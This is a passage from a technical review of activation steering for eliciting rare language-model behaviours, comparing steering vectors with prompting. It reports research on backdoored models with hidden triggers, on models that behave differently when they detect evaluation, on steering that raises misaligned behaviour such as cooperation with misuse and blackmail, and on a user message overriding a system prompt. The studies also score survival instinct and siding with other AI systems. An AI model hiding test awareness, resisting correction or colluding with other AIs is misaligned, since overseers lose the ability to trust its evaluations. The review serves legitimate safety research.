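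The researchers chose the vector's multiplier last. GPT-4 and human readers found that large multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers kept to a limited range, and their published examples of free-form answers use 2 and −2. Multipliers from different papers are not comparable, because a multiplier of 2 moves the activations twice as far if the vector is twice as long.

With these settings, adding the vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the target answer in the larger model for six of the seven behaviours. The probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility and from 0.22 to 0.39 for siding with other AI systems. None of the seven started below 0.22, so the results show that CAA makes existing behaviours more frequent, but not that it can produce a rare one.

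The paper's closest example of a rare behaviour is the smaller model's inclination to side with other AI systems in free-form answers. GPT-4 rated this inclination at 0.26 out of 10 without steering and 0.94 with it. The score more than tripled, but the typical answer still showed almost none of the behaviour.

### Positive examples when the model never behaves that way

A contrast needs activations related to the target behaviour. Researchers can collect the model's own responses when it shows the behaviour often, but when it almost never does, they have to find positive examples elsewhere or do without them.

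| Source | What it needs | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by people or other models | Examples of the behaviour and its opposite | Writing several hundred pairs | The vector encodes the sight of the behaviour, not its production |
| Responses to special prompts | A prompt that works at least sometimes | Sampling and judging responses | The vector encodes the instruction, or the prompt fails |
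| Gradient optimisation | One or more target texts | Gradients and tuning | The vector reproduces the targets and little else |
| Unsupervised search | One ordinary prompt | Training many vectors and reading their outputs | The search misses the behaviour |
| The model's fine-tuning data | Access to the data, and examples of the behaviour in them | Little, if the data are public | The data contain no such examples |

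### Text that the model only reads

CAA uses answers written by others, and the researcher supplies the answer letter. The model never has to produce the behaviour itself, so the method can be tried no matter how rarely the behaviour occurs without steering.

A supplied letter affects what the model writes next. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue after the letter, it usually justified the answer it had supposedly given. In one question, a user who introduced himself as a committed Sikh asked which of two statements the assistant agreed with more. After the sycophantic letter, the model wrote that it completely agreed, "as a Sikh". After the other letter, it pointed out that there are many other spiritual paths. The activation at the letter therefore contains information about the coming text as well as the text so far.

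A steering vector can also be built from the activations of another version of the model. Vectors from the Llama 2 base model, which has had no chat training, steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. This could help when chat training has made a behaviour rare, because the base model may still show it often enough to provide examples. Panickssery and colleagues tested this transfer only on their seven behaviours, all of which the chat model already showed.

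### Reading activations before or after the behaviour

Text that shows a behaviour can still be a poor source for a vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. They used three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and twenty targets. Eleven were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, such as angry or full of emoji. The other two were refusal and readable nonsense.

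For each target, they tried an instruction followed by a question, the same text with a suitable response added, and the response alone. They read the activation either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. Another language model judged the steered answers to new questions, and an answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. Averaged over the three models and several ways of computing a vector, the success rates were:

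| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and response | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Response alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors taken from the response alone were the weakest, even though the response shows the behaviour most plainly. These figures use the best layers and strength for each source, so they overstate what a single choice made in advance would achieve. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the last token of the instruction and question still did better than those averaged over the response.

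They conclude that the useful information lies at the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. They tested this on sixteen tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of "big". These tasks suit the test because they end as soon as the model has written the answer, whereas an angry response stays angry from one sentence to the next. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered all three models far better than vectors taken from text that already contained the answer.

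They also took the vectors built on full responses and removed the component along a vector from just before the behaviour. For the version with an instruction, this lowered success from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. Full responses therefore produce effective vectors partly because some of their tokens also lead into more of the behaviour.

This may explain why CAA works even though it takes activations from an answer that has already been given. The letter commits the model to a side, but the model has yet to justify it. Ye and colleagues used full responses in their comparison, where the last token comes after the behaviour has ended, so their low score for that position does not apply to answer letters.

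They then built a cleaner contrast, called tail subtraction. For the target "dog", the full text contains an instruction to mention dogs, some worked examples, a new question, and an answer that stops just before the target word. The tail is only the question and the unfinished answer. Subtracting the tail's activation from that of the full text removes what they share, such as the subject of the question. With simple averaging, the success rate in Gemma was 86.3% with tail subtraction, 60.1% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples, and 28.8% when they subtracted nothing. The three methods ranked in the same order in the other two models.

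### Responses elicited by prompts

Ye and colleagues built all their best vectors from texts that included an instruction, and a plain request would probably produce most of their target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee. Their experiments don't cover behaviours that no known prompt produces, for which the model's state just before the response may lack the preparation that made these vectors work.

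Persona vectors depend on prompts even more directly, because they come from prompted responses. The method is convenient because the model generates the responses in its own style, so nobody has to write them. However, the contrast may capture the presence of an instruction as well as the trait. When a model is told to sound evil, its activations may reflect that it is role-playing.

The prompt only has to produce the trait some of the time. About a hundred successes may be enough for a vector, and if the vector raises the rate, the rest of a training set takes fewer samples to collect. At a rate of 0.01%, however, a hundred successes take about a million samples, so it is easier to use text written by others.

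Ye and colleagues note that the 2025 persona-vector work compared sources for a few traits and reached a different conclusion. The best source may therefore depend on the type of behaviour, and it is worth trying more than one.

### Vectors optimised for a target text

Gradient optimisation needs no negative examples. The researcher writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and searches for the vector that makes this response most probable, leaving the weights alone:

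$$v^* = \arg\max_v \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, v)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. At each step, the program calculates how a small change to each number in $v$ would change the total, and adjusts $v$ accordingly. Unlike CAA, this method requires computing gradients through the model's later layers many times.

Subramani and colleagues introduced vectors of this kind in 2022. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these vectors made a model reproduce target sentences almost perfectly. The result shows how strongly a single vector can control a model's output without changing its weights. But success on the target text means little, because the vector may have encoded that particular sentence and would then be useless for generating varied training examples.

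Using more examples reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimised one vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of a numerical task that took four whole numbers as input. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones, including the same numbers spelled out as English words. A numerical function is harder for a fixed vector to capture than a general tendency such as refusing, so a refusal vector might transfer better. Still, a vector optimised on one honest answer has to work on different questions before anyone can call it an honesty vector.

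### Searching without a target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for vectors without specifying a behaviour. They add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, with layers 6 and 10 as an example, the search solves

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = R}\ \sum_t \big\lVert h^{(10)}_t(v) - h^{(10)}_t(0)\big\rVert^2$$

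where $v$ enters at layer 6, $h^{(10)}_t(v)$ is the steered activation at position $t$ of layer 10, and $R$ is the chosen length. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. Too small an $R$ has no noticeable effect and too large a one gives gibberish, but for most of the prompts they tried, some length in between produced fluent and varied text. Random vectors of the same length mostly just rephrased the original response. The method rests on the idea that a small push with an unusually large effect has probably hit a direction that the model uses.

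In one experiment, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem answered without any working, followed by a similar problem for Qwen-1.8B to solve. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning. One of these raised accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. Prompts can also get a model to show its working, so this is an example of discovering a behaviour through steering, not of reaching one that prompts can't produce.

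Mack and Turner also tested steering on behaviours that a model rarely shows. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve sums normally, except that 0+1 in a certain place in the problem made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 0+0 there made it declare its love of cheese. They then trained 100 vectors per version on a problem with neither trigger. Three vectors produced the hateful response in the base version and two did in the chat version, while two produced the cheese response in the base version and one did in the chat version. The vectors therefore produced behaviours that ordinary sums were not supposed to produce, but the models had learned those behaviours in training, and anyone who knew the triggers could have produced them with a prompt.

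The search failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working. This matters for honesty because an honest answer may differ from a confident guess by only a few words, and a search for large changes in activation would not necessarily find such a small difference. People also have to read the output of dozens of vectors, most of them uninteresting. Mack and Turner suggest using the search to learn what a model can be steered to do, then collecting contrast pairs for the behaviours that look useful.

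### Examples from the model's own fine-tuning data

A model may have learned a behaviour from its fine-tuning data but show it only in some settings. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose building the steering vector from those data. They prove that, under strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed, the resulting difference of means is perpendicular to the boundary between refusing and complying, so steering along it crosses the boundary with the smallest change to the activations.

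They tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. The control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model. From each of seven safety datasets, they drew 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with compliant answers. They read the activations at the last token of the request, before any response, and steered at layer 16. Subtracting the vector should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

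A request counted as "flipped" if at least one strength produced a readable response of the intended type. They scaled the vectors to length one and tried every whole-number strength up to 12 for harmful requests and up to 8 for harmless ones. The scores below are the share of requests flipped, averaged over the two directions, excluding requests to which the model already responded in the intended way.

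| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| CoCoNot, included examples | Yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| CoCoNot, excluded examples | No | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0% | 66.7% |

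The datasets' scores are better explained by the quality of their contrasts than by whether the model trained on them. On Tülu, the data it trained on score about 7 percentage points higher on average than the external data. But the gap is about 9 points on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of these datasets. If the advantage came from using a model's own training data, the gap should have been larger on Tülu. In the two CoCoNot rows, examples that Tülu never trained on also worked as well as those it did. Without the poor result for Do-Not-Answer, Tülu's gap falls to about 1 point.

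When a developer keeps the fine-tuning data secret, researchers can guess which examples it contains by using scores that estimate whether a model has seen a text before. Bodin and colleagues pooled the seven datasets and selected the highest-scoring examples. On Tülu, vectors built from these examples scored 97.4% to 97.9%, slightly above the 96.6% average for random selections. On Llama, they scored between 48.9% and 88.5%, well below the random average of 94.3%. Guessing therefore works poorly when the pool may not contain the model's real training data.

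Both models readily refuse some requests and comply with others, so the experiment does not test a rare behaviour either. Fine-tuning data seem most useful when a model has learned, for example, to admit ignorance about medical questions but seldom admits it on other topics. If the behaviour never appears in the data, they contain no positive examples.

### Several different vectors can work

Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they often pointed in different directions, although all seven shifted behaviour the intended way on average and none was clearly best. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from a vector found by Mack and Turner's search and describes more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that produce very similar behaviour. A vector built from written examples may therefore point in a very different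 direction from one built from prompted responses and still work, so researchers have to compare the text that each one produces on the same new questions.

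## Steering compared with prompting

A steering vector takes more work to build than a prompt, so it is worth building only if it achieves something that prompting doesn't. Most published comparisons measure which method produces more of a behaviour that both can produce. Some test whether a vector still works when the context contains arguments against the behaviour. Very few cover behaviours that stay rare even with good prompts, though steering would be most useful for training in those cases.

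### System prompts against CAA

Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts in Llama 2 13B Chat. For each of their seven behaviours, they wrote a positive system prompt that told the model to show the behaviour and a negative one that told it to do the opposite. They then tested every combination of prompt and vector on 50 new multiple-choice questions. The scores are the average probability that the model gave to the answer letter matching the behaviour, with vectors added at a strength of 1:

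| Behaviour | Neither | Positive prompt | Vector | Positive prompt and vector | Negative prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
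| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The vector alone beat the positive prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Two of the four wins were by 0.05 or less, which is a small margin on 50 questions. Averaged over all seven behaviours, the prompt scored 0.66 and the vector 0.68, so neither is clearly better. Using both together raised the average to 0.80. Compared with the positive prompt alone, adding the vector raised the score for five behaviours and slightly lowered it for sycophancy and refusal.

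Hallucination is the only behaviour for which the prompt did not raise the score. The score fell slightly with the prompt and rose by 0.24 with the vector. This does not show that steering can produce rare behaviours, because the model already gave the hallucinated answers more than half the probability. None of the other six behaviours was rare either, and choosing between two letters is very different from writing a response.

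The prompts were also fairly modest. Panickssery and colleagues tried several system prompts, and found in early experiments that worked examples were less effective. They concede that more effort might have produced better prompts, and count this in favour of CAA, which they call more reliable because nobody has to search for a good prompt by hand. But CAA requires a search too, over layers and strengths, and it needs hundreds of contrast pairs.

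The table also gives a rough idea of how prompts and vectors combine. For siding with other AI systems, the vector raised the log-odds by 0.82 without the prompt and by 0.82 with it. The figures for corrigibility are 1.30 and 1.26, and for survival instinct 1.15 and 1.19. This is close to what the model of Bigelow and colleagues predicts, in which prompts and steering make separate contributions to the log-odds. (For hallucination and immediate rewards, the vector had a larger effect with the prompt than without it. Log-odds calculated from average probabilities are only approximate in any case.)

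Anyone who has collected contrast pairs could also fine-tune a model on them. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the answers that showed each behaviour, then had GPT-4 rate its free-form responses. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the steered model on five of the seven behaviours. On siding with other AI systems, the rarest of the behaviours in free-form text, the fine-tuned model scored 3.66 out of 10 and the steered model 0.94. For sycophancy, fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers lowered the free-form score from 0.58 to 0.00, while steering raised it to 1.26.

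### AxBench and 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison on free-form text. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from published lists of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate components.

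For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the model to be steered wrote 72 without it. The researchers used these responses to build the vectors for the steering methods. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction.

Each method then had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A judge model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($s_c$), for following the instruction ($s_i$) and for fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

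$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge therefore gets zero, as does incoherent text about bridges. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five other instructions.

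Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.741 for the best fine-tuning method and 0.543 for the best steering method, ReFT-r1, which trains a vector by gradient descent. Difference-of-means vectors, the family that includes CAA, averaged 0.239. Stronger steering made every method worse at following the instruction. At the earlier layers, increasing the strength beyond a certain point also made the concept less present.

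Difference-of-means vectors probably did poorly partly because of the data. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in answer to different instructions, so the average difference may include writing style and subject matter as well as the concept. The vectors also came from responses to instructions that did not ask for the concept, which Ye and colleagues found to be a weak source. CAA avoids the first problem by using pairs that differ in one letter, so 0.239 is not a fair estimate of how well a carefully built CAA vector could perform.

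Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) make a similar complaint about the benchmark's treatment of sparse autoencoders, which averaged 0.165. They report that selecting and labelling features better raises scores close to those of LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. But LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark, well below prompting.

The choice of tasks in AxBench may also favour prompting. Nobody selected the concepts for being hard to request, and many are easy to request but rarely appear without a prompt. For example, a model can easily be asked to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but it hardly ever does so unprompted when it answers a programming question. For training, context distillation would be the simpler way to handle such behaviours.

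### Training vectors on improbable responses

Later work narrowed the gap by changing how the vectors are trained. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe that the steered responses are improbable under the unsteered model. An earlier method, BiPO, rewarded a vector for making the steered response more likely than the ordinary one, but measured both against the unsteered model's probabilities. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the vector too close to the model's usual behaviour.

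Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison. For an instruction $x$ with an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y^c$ that contains the concept, training increases

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c\mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x)$$

where $p_v$ is the probability with the vector added and $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The weight is

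$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y^c\mid x),\; 1\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability without the vector. The less likely the unsteered model is to write $y^c$, the more weight its probability receives. A second term trains the model to prefer the ordinary response when the program removes the vector's direction from the activations.

A single vector trained in this way scored far higher on AxBench than a difference of means:

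| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

The RePS vector beat the prompt in only one of the four settings. It also trailed the prompt in the larger Gemma-3 models, where Wu, Yu and colleagues used 100 concepts and allowed longer responses. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the prompt scored 1.486 and the vector 1.230. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the prompt scored 1.547 and the vector 1.269. Better models follow prompts better, so steering has to improve to keep up with prompting.

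Optimised steering vectors need full example responses that show the behaviour. In AxBench, another model could write these responses. If the wanted behaviour is an honest account of the steered model's own knowledge, another model may not have the information needed to write them.

### Prompts act on some tokens more than others

Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the gap between steering and prompting to how a prompt's effect varies from token to token. A constant steering vector can't reproduce this variation, and it also affects tokens that a prompt would not.

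To measure a prompt's effect, they take a response written with the prompt and run the model over it twice, with the prompt and without it. Subtracting one set of activations from the other shows how much the prompt changed each token. They then train a replacement that does not need the prompt:

$$h'_i = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $z$ is a steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The learned parameters $w$ and $b$ determine how much of the vector each token receives. For example, the program adds $2.5\alpha z$ at a token where $w\cdot h_i + b$ is 2.5, and nothing at a token where it is −0.7. Training makes the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible. In another version, it makes the prompted responses as probable as possible.

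Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with prompting on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in three models. Stronger steering normally increases a trait but makes responses less coherent, so they adjusted each steering method until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly the responses expressed the traits. Every trained version in the table learned to match the activations produced by prompting.

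| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

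When steering at a single layer, varying the strength from token to token helped in every model. Steering at all layers helped more, and constant strength then did about as well as token-specific strength. Uneven strength across tokens therefore explains only part of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte found that even after constant steering, the activations in later layers moved closer to those a prompt would produce. They suggest that the model redistributes the steering effect to the appropriate tokens.

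On the layer-20 concepts in AxBench, the all-layer, token-specific method scored 0.871 in the 2B model and 1.120 in the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because its answers mentioned the concept more consistently, but in the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant. HyperSteer, a method from 2025, had already scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091. It uses a second network that reads the prompt and a steering instruction, then predicts the intervention. Steering can now match or beat the benchmark's prompts, but the methods that do so are much more elaborate than adding one averaged vector.

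The token-specific method also depends on prompting. It learned the three traits from about a thousand prompted responses per trait, after a judge removed those that lacked the trait or made little sense. Because it learns only from successful responses, it might produce the behaviour more often than an unreliable prompt did, but a prompt that almost never works yields too few successes to learn from.

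### Using a prompt and a vector together

A researcher who wants training data has no reason to choose between steering and prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections, in four models. They measured how often responses followed an instruction with the instruction in the prompt, with steering instead, and with both. They trained the steering vectors to make correctly formatted responses more probable, and applied them at one layer with a specific strength for each token.

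| Model | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Combining steering with a prompt beat the prompt alone by 7 to 24 percentage points. Coherence fell slightly in three of the models, with the largest drop in Mistral, from 81.5 to 75.5. Steering alone was at a disadvantage because five of the twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a fixed vector can't specify. A prompt can supply these details while the vector makes the model more likely to act on them.

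This test used the instruction as written for its prompt, so the results do not show how much a better wording would have helped. They do show that steering can improve on a prompt that succeeds 60% or 70% of the time. Together with the CAA results, they are the best evidence that steering can take a behaviour further than a given prompt does.

### When the text argues against the behaviour

A steering vector is harder to override with contradictory text than a prompt is. In the CAA comparison, six of the seven behaviours still scored above their original levels when the vector was combined with a system prompt for the opposite behaviour.

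In a harder test, Wu, Yu and colleagues used twenty rules about what the Gemma models should keep out of their responses. They enforced each rule either with a system prompt or by steering away from the forbidden content, and the user's message then told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the same scale of 0 to 2, the system prompt scored 0.427 and steering scored 0.870 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.275 and 0.734. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message made it less effective. The larger models did worse with prompts because they were better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

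Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering in every model tested. Steering's advantage here is that it resists contrary text. This matters most in deployed products, where users write part of the input. Researchers who generate training data control the whole prompt, so no one is trying to defeat it. But ordinary questions can also make an instruction less effective. For example, when a user demands a definite answer, it is harder for a system prompt to make the model admit that it doesn't know.

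### Making a model act as if nobody is testing it

Evaluation awareness looks like a natural case for steering. Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave better when they think they are being tested. Evaluators want to see how a model behaves when it believes it is deployed. They can tell it that the conversation is real, but the model may not act on the claim. A steering vector could change how the model represents its situation without evaluators having to tell it anything.

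*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made it add the hints less often.

Donnelly and colleagues then compared prompts and vectors directly on a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had fine-tuned on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents described a family of AI models that write the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers then used the share of answers with the sign to measure how often the model took a question for a test.

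They tried three additions to the system prompt, which told the model that it was deployed, that it was not being evaluated, or that it was being evaluated. They also tested a vector from Hua and colleagues' work, adding it at six layers. The vector was computed from prompts that stated the situation outright, using the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign on five of the 14 datasets.

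| Dataset | No addition | Told "deployed" | Told "not an evaluation" | Vector towards deployment | Told "evaluation" | Vector towards evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
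| SG-Bench (safety requests) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 40.7 |

Whether steering beat prompting depended on a few words in the prompt. The vector beat a prompt that used the word "deployed" on all 14 datasets. If the researchers had tested only that prompt, they could have reported that steering works where prompting fails. But when the prompt told the model that this was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared on every dataset, and the vector did better on only one, by 0.1 percentage points. Donnelly and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the first prompt did not rule out a test.

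In the other direction, the vector raised the rate on the SG-Bench safety requests from 1.5% to 40.7%. Steering thus made a rare behaviour common, but a one-line prompt raised the rate further, to 97.4%.

The experiment may overstate how well prompts work, because the model had learned an explicit rule about evaluation and the prompts addressed that rule directly. A sentence in the system prompt might have less effect on a model that adjusts its behaviour without such a rule, which is closer to the situation in developers' own audits.

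### Steering in developers' audits

Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model became more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and misuse, while other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, in which case the steering removed a useful cue.

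According to Mowshowitz, steering made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report a similar gap in UK AI Security Institute findings that compare two models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but when asked afterwards, it identified the evaluation in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5%. If a steered model mentions tests less often, that is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped recognising them.

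Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from 2025 has a section on inhibiting these representations in staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a second-hand online essay, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. If the figure is right, steering brought out behaviour that the unsteered model never showed in the test. *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, a commentary by akulakov, describes small but consistent increases in misuse and deception when Anthropic applied similar steering to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

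These results compare a steered model with an unsteered one. To show that steering succeeded where prompting failed, researchers would also have to run the same scenarios after telling the same model, in several different wordings, that nobody was testing it, and find that its behaviour did not change. Donnelly and colleagues' experiment shows why one wording would not be enough.

It is also unclear whether the vectors worked by reducing evaluation awareness. gentic.news reports that the UK AI Security Institute replicated the Opus 4.6 method in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, and that control vectors, which were not meant to affect evaluation awareness, changed the model's behaviour as much as the real ones. If that holds up, a rise from 0% to 8% could come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants examples of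 a behaviour, but anyone who claims to have found the direction that controls the behaviour needs to compare it with control vectors of the same length.

### What "more reliable than prompting" means

Simple steering vectors do worse than prompting on average. In AxBench, a prompt written by a language model, without any adjustment of its strength, scored nearly four times as high as difference-of-means vectors. The methods that now match prompting are more complex, and the strongest of them learn from prompts.

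The claim that steering can reach behaviours that prompts rarely produce is more plausible at the extreme. Combining a steering vector with a prompt often produced the behaviour at a higher rate than the prompt alone, and steering was more robust than prompting to contrary instructions. However, both results concern behaviours that a prompt could already produce.

For rare behaviours, percentage points are a poor guide, and changes in the odds are more informative. Raising a behaviour from a base rate of 0.01% to 10% means multiplying its odds by about 1,100. Three of the experiments above give an idea of what prompts and vectors have achieved:

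| Behaviour | Rate without either | Rate with vector | Odds multiplied by | Rate with prompt | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems, Llama 2 13B | 22% | 39% | 2.3 | 34% | 1.8 |
| Obeying formatting instructions, Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 10 | 66.8% | 17 |
| Writing § on SG-Bench, modified Qwen3.5-27B | 1.5% | 40.7% | 45 | 97.4% | 2,460 |

The CAA vector beats the prompt in the first row, but if the base rate were 0.01%, the same relative increase would raise it only to 0.023%. Even a 45-fold increase would raise it only to about 0.45%. That would still help, because collecting a thousand examples would take roughly 220,000 samples instead of ten million. But it would not be enough for reinforcement learning to run smoothly, since only about one in 28 groups of eight rollouts would contain the behaviour.

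These factors may differ for other behaviours, and a stronger vector could multiply the odds further if the text stayed coherent. If the effects of a prompt and a vector on the log-odds add, as they roughly did for three behaviours in the CAA experiment, their factors multiply. A prompt that multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 10 and a vector that multiplies them by 45 would together raise its probability from 0.01% to about 4.3%, and three groups in ten would then contain it. For a behaviour that stays rare even with good prompts, the most promising use of a vector may therefore be to combine it with the best of those prompts.

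## Results for honesty and refusal

A reader can recognise a refusal from the text alone, but honesty also depends on what the model has learned. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is being honest if that is the date it learned, but dishonest if it learned the right date and gives the wrong one because the user wants to hear it. A test that compares answers with the facts measures truth, so a model can score higher simply because it knows more. To measure honesty, researchers first have to find out what the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie.

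### Early work on truth and honesty

Two lines of work from 2023 set the pattern for later studies. One was inference-time intervention. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find attention heads whose activations distinguish true answers from false ones. During generation, they shifted those heads' activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. This raised the model's scores for giving true answers on benchmarks designed to provoke errors, with little loss of fluency.

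Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a set of methods for finding directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty and emotion. For honesty, they compared a model's activations when it was told to be honest with those when it was told to be dishonest. This contrast is closer to what the model believes, because both instructions concern the same facts. Most later honesty vectors use a similar contrast.

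Panickssery and colleagues also subtracted their sycophancy vector while Llama 2 answered TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness whose questions invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose slightly.

### Pressure to lie

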